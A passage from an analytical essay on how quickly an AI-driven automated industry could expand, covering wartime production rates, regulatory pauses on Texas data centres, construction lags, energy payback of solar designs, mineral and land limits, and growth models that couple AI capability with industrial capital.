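Today's suppliers would be starting late, however. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of the parts for one humanoid at roughly $30,000 to $150,000. Suppliers won't invest in dedicated production lines while sales are low, and sales stay low while the robots are expensive. Melonee Wise, formerly chief product officer at the robot maker Agility Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum for *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* that demand was a bigger problem than production, because nobody had found work for several thousand humanoids in one facility. Robots that could do most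 manual jobs would solve the demand problem, but the reducer plants would still have to be built.

### What wartime industry managed

Wars offer the closest examples of governments and companies suddenly wanting far more of a complicated product. Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth in production before and after demand jumped. The last column gives the doubling time at the faster rate.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
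|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

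These examples support the idea that one industry can double in well under a year when money hardly matters. But synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry, despite huge government spending and wartime urgency.

They are weaker evidence about a whole economy. American car companies could make tanks and aircraft quickly because they stopped making cars and could take steel and workers from other industries. An industrial explosion would have to expand steel, power and construction as well. Between 1940 and 1944, total American output grew by about three-quarters, with government direction, rationing and many unemployed people to hire. This was slightly slower than the four-year doubling of electricity in the planner's model.

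The two Ukrainian examples also suggest that urgent demand may not be enough to expand production quickly. From 2022, Western governments wanted more shells, but production grew much more slowly than wartime tank production had. Companies were reluctant to build plants that might stand empty after the war, and owners of robot factories could be reluctant too if they doubted that demand would last.

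### Delays in adoption

Companies often take years to adopt a technology that already works, because they have to find uses for it, retrain people, rewrite contracts and wait for old equipment to wear out. Binder replies that AI workers would fit into companies more like newly hired skilled workers than like trains or cars, which needed new tracks and roads. People also adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet.

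That evidence concerns software, which a customer can try in a browser for a few dollars. A factory owner who wants robots has to buy equipment, stop a production line and accept the blame if something breaks. Adoption is probably fastest in new factories, which have no old equipment to remove. An industrial explosion would consist largely of new factories, so estimates of the delay based on old plants may be too long.

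Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AI able to replace human workers will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is fair when estimating the calendar date of an industrial explosion, but three extra years on top of five would matter a great deal to someone planning how to respond after such AI exists.

### The Texas pause

Governments and voters can also refuse to let companies build. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state regulators to stop new data centres from connecting to the main Texas grid until an audit was complete. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), developers had to disclose their finances, owners, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and other effects on neighbours. Large customers, about 90% of them data centres, had asked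 for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand.

Most of those projects were never likely to be built. When the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests in September, it placed only 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first planning study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so the pause delayed much less construction than the total requested.

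In September, Abbott added a second pause on environmental permits, and regulators resumed issuing them eight weeks later. The grid pause was apparently still in force on 28 November, with ERCOT's reports due on 10 December.

The order also had large gaps. It exempted data centres that generate their own power and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. So developers could install gas turbines on site, as Musk's company had done in Memphis. After permits resumed, SpaceX received one for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, Fox 7 Austin reports in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

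So far, this fits Binder's view that regulation slows construction but can't stop it. Binder argues that if one state bans the robots, the builders will move to a neighbouring state, which will collect the profits. But neighbouring states may not want the builders either. New York had begun a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, and in September the board of Loudoun County in Virginia, one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, voted to pause new applications.

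The opposition in Texas came from both parties. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws, as La Nación reports in *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Voters had many other reasons to choose between the two candidates, so the result is weak evidence of their views on data centres. But it shows that a politician could promise a longer pause in a state that had courted the industry and still win.

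Data centres are also only one part of automated industry. They are easy to oppose because they employ few people and bring neighbours few obvious benefits. People might welcome robot factories more if the factories made goods cheaper, or much less if they forced the local car plant to close.

### Whether refusal only postpones growth

A single pause delays growth but does not change the later growth rate. Requiring a permit for every new plant could lower the growth rate for as long as the rule lasted, because waiting for permits lengthens the construction lag each time industry expands. In the 71-industry model with half of output reinvested, raising the average lag from half a year to a year delays the first doubling by a year and a half and also slows later doublings.

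Forethought's summary claims roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". This is reasonable if it refers to the cost of existing rules, because the 2017 tables include what companies bought to comply with them. The tables don't cover rules that voters might demand once industry began to double every year or two.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined nine objections, including regulation, to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. They found such growth plausible but did not think anyone should be highly confident of it, partly because nobody knew how strictly governments would regulate AI.

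Binder's last reply is that every country would have to refuse the robots, since any country that allowed them would soon be much richer. The formula for the first doubling gives a rough idea of how much time the others would have. If a country with 1% of world output invested 30% of its GDP in automated industry, or 0.3% of world output, its automated sector would match the present world economy after about 11 years with the same values of *r* and *k*, compared with 4.5 years if the whole world invested 13%.

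So refusal by nearly every country would delay the change by about six years, if the one willing country could get everything it needed. Very few small countries could. A country that lacked its own advanced chips, machine tools or minerals would have to import them, and a handful of companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them. If those countries agreed to withhold them, a small country would first have to develop substitutes, which could take decades. The reply is much stronger if the willing country is China or the United States, either of which could build most of an industrial base by itself.

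## What could speed the copying up, and what limits it

The yearly doubling calculated earlier assumes that robots take over factories like those of 2017 and nothing else changes. Factory owners would have good reasons to make many other changes, and better designs and accumulated experience could let industry copy itself faster. Construction times, energy, minerals and eventually land would limit its growth.

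### Factories designed for robots

Binder estimates that redesign could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, even if nobody invents anything new.

The simplest change is to leave out whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, staff lunches and payroll departments. Binder removed such purchases from the input-output tables row by row, which raised the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Some of the cuts are guesses, such as 10% off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings. But most of the saving comes from offices, which robots clearly don't need, and Binder trusts this step most.

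Less durable equipment would also make more sense in a fast-growing economy. Moorhouse's summary of the interview with Binder calls such equipment "cheap, disposable, infrastructure". For example, a $1,000 machine might last 20 years, while a $500 machine that does the same work lasts only five. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $80 a year and the less durable one about $115. At 100% interest, which an economy that doubles every year would have, the durable machine costs $1,000 a year and the less durable one $516.

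It is hard to know how far owners could take this, since foundations still have to bear their loads and cables still have to carry their current. Binder used limits that Claude estimated for each type of equipment, which are not based on measurements. With these limits, the growth rate rises from the original 0.68 to a little under 0.85.

Better management adds less. Binder assumes that AI closes about a third of the gap between average factories and those at the 90th percentile. Half of that gain only saves labour, which is already cheap in an automated economy.

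Cheap labour matters more because it gives companies a reason to buy less machinery. Robots and compute would cost about 8% as much as the workers they replace, and in Binder's central case half of all industries respond by more than halving the equipment they need per unit of output. This is a long extrapolation, because economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, not to a 92% fall.

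Old factories are better evidence because people actually ran them. Binder identified 97 goods that are similar enough to compare across decades, then calculated the fastest possible growth if each good could be made with the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Choosing an old method means accepting everything that went with it, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 buildings and 1972 law firms. The fastest-growing mix uses the oldest methods for much of heavy industry.

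| What changes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No human facilities | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| No human facilities, better management, shorter-lived equipment, more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, no human facilities, better management, shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

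The third row is the most convincing of the faster ones, because it compares goods by the tonne or kilowatt-hour. The last row also compares machinery by its inflation-adjusted value, and a dollar's worth of machinery from 1987 may not do the same work as a dollar's worth from 2017. Old factories were also often dirtier, and some of the equipment companies have added since then controls pollution.

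All the rates in the table assume that builders never wait for permits and match the fastest demonstrated construction times. Binder also did not recalculate how running out of good mines and oil wells would affect the redesigned economy. That omission may matter more than any of the doubtful engineering estimates, because replacing fossil fuels with today's solar panels would greatly slow growth.

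### Learning from experience

Companies usually get better at making something as they make more of it. On a learning curve, the cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. If three doublings halve the cost, each one cuts it by about 21%.

Halving the cost of robots and other equipment doubles the growth rate, so Forethought uses learning curves to estimate how quickly growth would accelerate. It expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. This range comes from other industries because no trustworthy data exist for robots.

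| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doublings of what |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Production |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Production |
| Energy | 2–10 | Production |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Production |
| Robots (ARK Invest, no raw data) | 1 | Production |
| Farming | 2–10 | Research effort |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research effort |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | Research effort |

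Forethought lists all of these as doublings of production, but the last three come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared productivity with the amount of research. The figure for chips is the inverse of the one given earlier, which was five doublings of performance for each doubling of research. Production and research won't necessarily grow together in an automated economy.

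The range of one to five also looks somewhat optimistic. Costs typically fall by 10–20% with each doubling of production, so halving them takes three to seven doublings.

A deeper problem with using prices is that a company can halve the cost of a product by replacing workers with machines, which does nothing to help machines copy themselves. American companies made this substitution for seven decades after 1947, which is why the maximum growth rate fell even as they gained experience. In an automated economy, companies would try to save equipment instead, so the past may understate what they could achieve, but nobody has measured a learning curve for machine time alone.

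A reader commenting on Forethought's note suggests that learning could be faster, because the curve should depend on how intelligent the learner is. An AI system that compares every weld in a thousand factories would probably learn more from each doubling than human engineers do. It would still have to wait for some evidence, such as how a new bearing wears after a year of use.

On Forethought's range, the total elasticity is between 1.2 and 2, so growth would accelerate for as long as the learning curve held. (This counts only experience gained in production. Deliberate research could speed growth up further.)

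### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

A factory under construction ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. That matters little when the economy grows by 3% a year, but a lot when it doubles in a few months.

Suppose that each unit of capital can make *r* units of new capital a year, and that new capital starts working *L* years after someone makes it. The capital that starts work today was made *L* years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*gL*). The growth rate is therefore

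*g* = *r* *e*^(−*gL*)

Since *g* appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved by trial and error or by computer. With a lag of half a year, growth is about 0.70 a year when *r* is 1 and about 2.65 when *r* is 10, so equipment that is ten times as productive makes the economy grow less than four times as fast.

| New capital per unit of capital per year (*r*) | Doubling time with no lag | Lag of 0.1 years | Lag of 0.5 years | Lag of 1 year |
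|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 9.1 months | 11.8 months | 14.7 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 4.9 months | 7.3 months | 9.8 months |
| 5 | 1.7 months | 2.4 months | 4.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 10 | 0.8 months | 1.5 months | 3.1 months | 4.8 months |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the effective lag at about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which would make the lag about three months, though most factories take one to two years. In the same calculation, a two-year lag on all buildings reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.49 a year if equipment arrives immediately.

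Robot crews and prefabricated parts could shorten these delays, but some processes would still take time. Silicon wafers spend about 90 days in an advanced chip fab, and engineers have to heat a new smelter slowly for a week or more so that its lining doesn't crack. Binder thinks AI could cut most production cycles to a third of their present length, but not the growing season of a crop.

Binder's lags also leave out queueing time. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but a customer today may wait years for one because manufacturers have so many orders. Queues would be short in an economy growing steadily with the right mix of industries, but they could be very long in the first few years, when everyone wants the same transformers.

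### How long a power station takes to repay its own energy

An economy that copies itself also has to copy its power supply. The energy payback time is how long a power source must run to generate the energy used to build it. If the payback time is *T* years, and all the energy goes into building more of the same source, the supply can grow at a rate of at most 1/*T* a year. The rest of industry can't grow faster than this for long, even with better robots.

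Today's utility-scale solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder calculates that with power from such panels, all fuel use converted to electricity and no human facilities, the automated economy could grow at about 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months. With the present energy mix, the same economy would grow at 1.15 a year, doubling about every seven months. Neither figure includes construction lags.

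This casts some doubt on the baseline of roughly yearly doubling. The baseline accounts for the end of cheap fossil fuels only by doubling the equipment needed for mining and drilling, so it still reaches 0.70 a year before lags. A fuller calculation in the series replaces the whole grid, and at projected 2030 costs it gives 0.45 a year for solar with four hours of batteries and 0.50 for nuclear power. Four hours of storage certainly wouldn't last a night, and a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that it is far too little for a reliable supply.

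Much better solar power seems possible. Most of the material in a solar panel protects it for 25 years outdoors, which makes little sense when the economy will be many times larger long before then. Binder has designed a system intended to last one year. Its panel is a plastic film, rolled out across the ground like the sheeting farmers use to suppress weeds and held down with steel staples. The film contains two thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre in total, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel.

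At a sunny site, each square metre would deliver about 40 watts on average and take about 4 million joules to make, so the film alone would repay its energy in little more than a day. The equipment around it takes longer. For a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres, the payback time divides as follows:

| Part of the system | Energy payback time |
|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to charge the batteries | 1.8 days |
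| Cables, voltage converters and transmission line | 6.6 days |
| Iron-air batteries | 2.0 days |
| Total | 10.4 days |

Better solar cells would not help much, because the cables and converters take far more energy to make than the panels. More efficient metal production would not help much either, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum. Even if every material in the system took only that minimum to produce, the system would still need 3.4 days to generate the energy used to make it.

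These times leave out the factories that make the parts. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for about 16 days before it has used as much energy as it took to build. The construction energy hardly matters if the cell runs for many years. But the average age of equipment in an economy growing at rate *g* is 1/*g*, so at very high growth rates most cells are only a few weeks old, and the energy used to build them is still a large share of the total.

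Binder adds up this effect across 36 processes. If *T* is the payback time without factories, the maximum growth rate satisfies

*gT* + *g*²*S* = 1

where *S* is the sum, over all the processes, of each one's share of *T* multiplied by the time its equipment takes to break even. With *T* at 10.4 days and *S* at 154 square days, *g* is about 0.054 a day, and the shortest possible doubling time is 13 days. Construction lags lengthen it to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with and without storage and long transmission lines, the limit stays between about ten days and a month, even with a 12-day delay every time materials move from one plant to the next.

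Claude helped design the system and estimated the size of the factories, but nobody has built anything like it. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but they are not yet in large-scale commercial use. One of the battery catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year. The design leaves a large margin for error, though. If the whole system failed after three months, it would still have generated almost nine times the energy used to make it. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the limit would be 32 days instead of 13.

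The two-week doubling time is a limit for energy alone, not a forecast for the whole economy. If energy were free and other methods stayed the same, the growth rate in Binder's tables would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel, machine tools and other equipment would hold growth back. So cheap solar power could restore the growth lost by giving up fossil fuels and add a little more. To double in weeks, the economy would also need robots, vehicles and chips that take far less equipment to make, and these have long supply chains whose limits are hard to calculate from physics.

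### Oil and metals

An automated economy would probably start with the fuels it already had. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. About a third of the oil used so far went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. On that basis, building that much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. The recoverable oil would be enough for that, but not for an economy five times as large as today's.

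The reader who criticised the battery estimate also pointed out that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas. People have used only 16% of the recoverable gas, and there is enough coal for many doublings. Burning it all would be catastrophic for the climate, which is a stronger reason than scarcity to stop using fossil fuels.

Metals are easier, because people can recycle them and because the commonest ones are abundant. As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. The table shows how many times more mining equipment each tonne would then require:

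| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (strong magnets), iridium (some hydrogen equipment) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Binder finds that worse ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings, because metal mining uses a small share of industry's equipment. Manufacturers could also switch materials. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

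Copper could become a harder limit later. Miners now dig ore with about 0.5% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder's figures suggest that copper would begin to limit solar expansion before panels covered most of the world's land, which is when Binder says the limit would begin. Covering all land would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, but known reserves are just under 1 billion tonnes and identified resources are 1.5 to 2.1 billion. Panels on a fifth of the land would use up the reserves, and the rest of the economy needs copper too.

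Caesium and iodine would run short earlier, at about five times the world's present power use. Iodine can come from seawater at a higher price, and other perovskites don't need caesium. Shortages like these would force engineers to redesign the panels, but probably wouldn't stop growth.

### Very small machines

Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones. If a lathe is a fifth the size in every dimension and its cutting tool moves at the same speed, it finishes a proportionally smaller part in a fifth of the time. The part and the lathe both weigh 125 times less, so the lathe makes its own weight in parts five times faster.

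*It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine* proposes building a whole workshop this way, shrinking a normal machine shop with 6,250 kilograms of equipment to a 50-kilogram "Autofac" operated by a robot. The paper estimates that such workshops could double in number about every five weeks, then build larger machines when people wanted full-sized goods. But some processes don't get faster as they shrink. For example, small ovens lose heat quickly, and small motors are less efficient.

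In older designs, too, smaller machines tend to copy themselves faster, though the pattern is less consistent than the designers suggest. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1995 proposal by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt for colonies of solar-powered machines called auxons, which would use dirt and air to make more solar panels and more auxons. Each 20-kilogram auxon would take about 140 days to copy itself. A 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s would take a year, and a 443-tonne space probe would take nearly 54 years.

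*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* fits these designs to a rule in which copying time grows with the fourth root of mass, so a machine 16 times lighter copies itself twice as fast. By that rule, the probe should take about one and a half times as long as the lunar factory, rather than 54 times as long. None of the three machines exists, so the copying times are their designers' guesses.

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to end with nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build almost any structure that physics allows. It cites fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations can double in about six weeks, as evidence that such machines could double in days or weeks. These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they eat food made by other organisms. A fairer comparison would include the plants that produce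 the food, just as the calculation for an economy includes its mines and power stations. Algae live on light, water and simple chemicals, and the fastest double every few hours, but they can't make steel or send electricity across a country.

Space would also limit very small machines. If identical machines sit side by side on the ground and each puts its copies next to itself, the ones in the middle soon have no room left. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that with hexagonal machines, doubling stops after five generations, after which only machines at the edge can make copies. To keep doubling, the machines would have to move their copies elsewhere, which takes time and energy.

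Long-distance transport and power lines would add back much of the energy required in Binder's solar design, whatever the size of the machines. Binder can't rule out that the energy supply could double in several days if nanotechnology did everything locally. This is far more speculative than the redesigned factories or even the plastic solar film, since nobody knows how to build such machines.

### Running out of land

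Any solar-powered economy eventually runs out of places to put panels. At 40 watts per square metre, panels on all of the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. People now use about 18 terawatts, so energy use could grow about 330-fold, which is a little more than eight doublings.

That leaves room for a lot of learning. If the economy starts with a doubling time of one year, and its growth rate doubles after every *m* doublings of the stock, then the doubling time falls to *X*^(−1/*m*) years once the stock is *X* times as large.

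| Doublings of the stock for each doubling of the growth rate (*m*) | Doubling time when panels cover all land | Years taken to get there | Doubling time when they cover a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 1.4 | 11 days |
| 2 | 20 days | 2.7 | 63 days |
| 3 | 53 days | 3.7 | 113 days |
| 5 | 114 days | 5.0 | 181 days |
| No learning | 1 year | 8.4 | 1 year |

Forethought reached much shorter doubling times with a similar method. By the end of its middle case, robots double every few hours, and by the end of its fastest case, they double in less than a second. The difference comes mainly from the starting point. Forethought began with the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots that existed in 2025 and calculated that sunlight could power 10¹⁴ of them, which leaves room for 30 doublings. But robots can't multiply without steel mills, power stations and machine tools. The world already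 has so many of these that they have only about eight doublings left, which would give them much less time to improve. Forethought gives the same warning about other types of equipment, and the warning seems decisive.

Some of the times in the table are implausibly short. The limit for Binder's solar system is a doubling time of ten days to a month, so 20 days is within the range but one day is far beyond it. Construction lags would also have to shrink. With a lag of five weeks, doubling in 20 days would require equipment about 60 times as productive as at the start, rather than 18 times, and with a lag of half a year, several thousand times as productive. A doubling time of two to six months before land becomes scarce looks more plausible, if learning continues at the rates Forethought suggests.

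The amount of usable land is partly a political question, because people need farms and homes and would presumably want to keep some forests. Covering a tenth of the land allows only about five doublings. Floating panels on the oceans could add nearly two doublings to the total for all land, but at a higher cost. The figure of 40 watts describes a sunny site, so it is too high for much of the world, including Siberia.

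The calculation assumes that energy use grows in proportion to the stock of equipment. In an economy devoted to copying itself, metal would make up a much larger share of output than it does today, so the economy would probably use more energy per machine at first and reach the limit sooner. Later machines might need less energy. If they used half as much for the same work, the economy would have room for one more doubling, and with an *m* of 2 the final doubling time would fall from 20 days to 14.

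## When the two kinds of growth together accelerate

The estimates of copying speed so far have held AI capability fixed. But a larger industry would make more chips, and better AI running on those chips would help industry expand. Two processes that would each slow down alone can speed up together if each boosts the other strongly enough.

### A model with two equations

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how strong the links have to be. *C* is AI capability and *K* is the stock of industrial capital, including chips. They grow by

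d*C*/d*t* = *C*^*p* · *K*^*a*

d*K*/d*t* = *s* · *C*^*b* · *K*^*q*

where *s* depends on the share of output that owners reinvest. The four exponents are elasticities:

- *p* is the effect of capability on its own improvement.
- *a* is the effect of industry on AI progress, mainly through compute.
- *b* is the effect of capability on the expansion of industry.
- *q* is the effect of industry on its own expansion.

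If *p* and *q* are both below one, capability and industry would each slow down without the other. Together they accelerate when

*ab* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The condition comes from comparing the two growth rates. When capability rises by 1%, its own growth rate falls by (1 − *p*)%, and when industry grows by 1%, the growth rate of capability rises by *a*%. Capability growth therefore speeds up only if industry is growing more than (1 − *p*)/*a* times as fast as capability. By the same reasoning, industrial growth speeds up only if industry is growing less than *b*/(1 − *q*) times as fast as capability. Both can be true only if (1 − *p*)/*a* is less than *b*/(1 − *q*), which is the condition above.

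With *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, AI progress speeds up only if industry grows more than 1.25 times as fast as capability. If *q* is 0.4, industry speeds up only if it grows less than 0.83 times as fast as capability, so the two can't speed up together. If *q* is 0.9, that upper limit is 5, so both speed up when industry grows between 1.25 and 5 times as fast as capability.

In the table, capability and industry both start out growing at 10% a year.

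| *q* | *ab* compared with (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | Growth of capability and industry after 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 < 0.30 | 8.3% and 8.3% | 7.1% and 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 = 0.20 | 9.1% and 11.0% | 9.0% and 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 > 0.05 | 11.7% and 20.7% | 31% and 62% |

In the last row, both quantities become infinite after 51 years, so the exponents would have to fall before then. For about the first ten years, though, capability grows at slightly under 10%, because industry has not yet grown enough to help. AI progress alone would show no sign of the later acceleration during that decade.

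The reinvestment share does not appear in the condition. Reinvesting more makes everything happen sooner, but it can't turn fading growth into accelerating growth.

Automating labour raises *q*. With a fixed human workforce, *q* is roughly the elasticity of output to capital, which economists usually put between 0.3 and 0.5. Full automation brings it close to one. When *q* is exactly one, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so growth accelerates if *a* and *b* are even slightly above zero.

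But the acceleration may be very slow. If *b* is only 0.1, capability has to rise about a thousandfold to double industry's growth rate. Scarce land and minerals would also keep *q* a little below one at first and lower it further as industry approached its physical limits.

### Automating production and automating research

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several decades of growth models and examines what happens if machines take over production, research or both.

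Automating production raises growth in nearly all the models considered. In the simplest case, output depends only on the number of machines and on how many new machines each one can build in a year. If the number each machine can build stays the same, growth is fast but steady. If technology raises that number by 2% a year, the economy's growth rate also rises by 2% a year, from 60% to 61.2% in the first year. Growth then accelerates, but its rate takes 35 years to double.

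Natural resources weaken this result less than one might expect. Land and minerals earn less than 5% of income today. If that share stayed the same, automation would raise capital's share from about a third to 95%. In this version of the model, the growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by one minus capital's share. With technology improving at 1% a year, economic growth would rise from 1.5% to 20% a year and then stay there.

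But the share might not stay the same. If industry can't find substitutes for some resource, that resource becomes increasingly expensive and eventually stops growth. Trammell and Korinek consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth. That is reassuring at today's growth rates, but an industry that doubled every year would use up a five-thousandfold margin in about 12 years.

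Automating research while people still do the production has much less certain effects. Studies of the whole American economy suggest that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a third of 1%. So even if machines do the research, each improvement in technology funds too little extra research to keep technology growing at the same pace, and growth still depends on population. If the population grows 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run technological progress from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

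A large burst of research could come first. By the Carlsmith estimate that Binder uses, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. The capacity of these chips has been doubling roughly every ten months. Even a temporary burst could have a permanent effect if it led to robots that automated production.

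Trammell and Korinek give reasons why machines might get more from research than people have. Developers could copy the most capable system as often as they liked, whereas a growing human profession has to recruit less talented people. Adjusting for this decline in average talent raises the ratio from about a third to three-fifths. AI systems can also grow larger as well as more numerous, so one system might combine more ideas at once than any human brain can. For chips and software, the measured ratio is already above one, as Forethought also estimated.

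Market incentives could slow this acceleration. A company profits from an invention until a rival invents something better. If inventions came faster and faster, the profitable period would shrink towards zero, and companies would have little reason to pay for research. The problem would matter less to a government, or to a company so far ahead that it had no serious rival.

When machines do both production and research, the model has the same form as the two equations above. Output is *A* · *K*^*α*, where *A* is technology and *α* is the elasticity of output to capital, and technology grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(−*β*) · *K*^*ξ*. Growth accelerates if

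*ξ*/(1 − *α*) > *β*

This is the earlier condition with *p* = 1 − *β*, *a* = *ξ*, *b* = 1 and *q* = *α*. If *ξ*/*β* is a third, as estimated for the whole economy, growth accelerates when *α* is above two-thirds. Today *α* is about a third, but full automation would bring it close to one.

### Increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu reach almost the same threshold by a slightly different route. Production on its own has constant returns to scale, because a second identical factory with the same inputs makes as much as the first. But one design can serve any number of factories. Doubling the number of factories and doubling what each can make from the same inputs quadruples output. An economy that can expand its ideas along with everything else therefore has increasing returns, meaning doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

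Rich economies have not accelerated in this way because they can't manufacture workers, a limit that AI labour would remove. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would then accelerate, even though ideas get harder to find, if the elasticity of output to all the inputs that investment can expand is above 0.68.

This argument is strong because it doesn't rely on optimistic assumptions about research. Its estimate for the whole economy is much lower than the estimates for chips or software. But it assumes that AI replaces workers almost everywhere. If important tasks still depend on people, the elasticity may fall back below the threshold.

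They also show that growth can be very fast without increasing returns. Suppose technology stands still but companies can build AI workers for $15,000 each, a figure based on the computing needs of a human brain. The economy then grows by more than 30% a year if it invests at least 20% of its output, a normal investment rate for a rich country. The $15,000 covers only compute and electricity. If an average AI worker also needed part of a robot body and cost $50,000 in all, the same growth would require investing about 46% of output. Growth in this model is fast but constant, so it would count as "explosive" by their paper's definition without accelerating in the sense used here.

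### People and ideas before AI

A loop of this kind may already have operated for most of human history, with people in place of machines. More people had more ideas, and those ideas improved farming and tools, which fed a still larger population. The economist Michael Kremer expressed this in equations in the 1990s. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Kremer examined population estimates covering the last million years and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. If that holds exactly, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A population that took 1,000 years to double would take 500 years to double again and 250 the next time, and would become infinite after 2,000 years.

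In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. On that date the population was a little over 8 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

The loop weakened because rising output no longer increased the number of people who might have ideas, though ideas continued to raise output. For most of history, better harvests mainly allowed more children to survive, so the population grew and incomes stayed low. As countries industrialised, parents began to have fewer children, and families used the extra output to live better. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth in world output also stopped speeding up in the middle of the 20th century, as this account predicts.

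Kremer found some further support in regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. One would expect this order if more people produce more ideas. But four or five regions make a very small sample, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming.

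The long-run data are disputed. There are no censuses from the Stone Age, so estimates for early dates are mostly guesses from archaeology. Researchers often fill the gaps between estimates by assuming smooth growth, which may partly create the smooth acceleration they then find. Even good data might fit a different pattern, with slow growth for thousands of years followed by one sudden change around the Industrial Revolution. Erdil and Besiroglu cite David Roodman and Ben Garfinkel on this debate, and accept that other accounts put more weight on institutions such as property rights and courts.

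The historical record makes it plausible that growth speeds up when output can be turned into more thinkers, and stops speeding up when extra output no longer produces more of them. But the record is too uncertain to give an exponent for forecasting AI growth. The delays also differ, since ancient farmers needed generations to turn a better harvest into more inventors, while a company can turn revenue into more AI workers as soon as chips are available.

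### A network of research sectors

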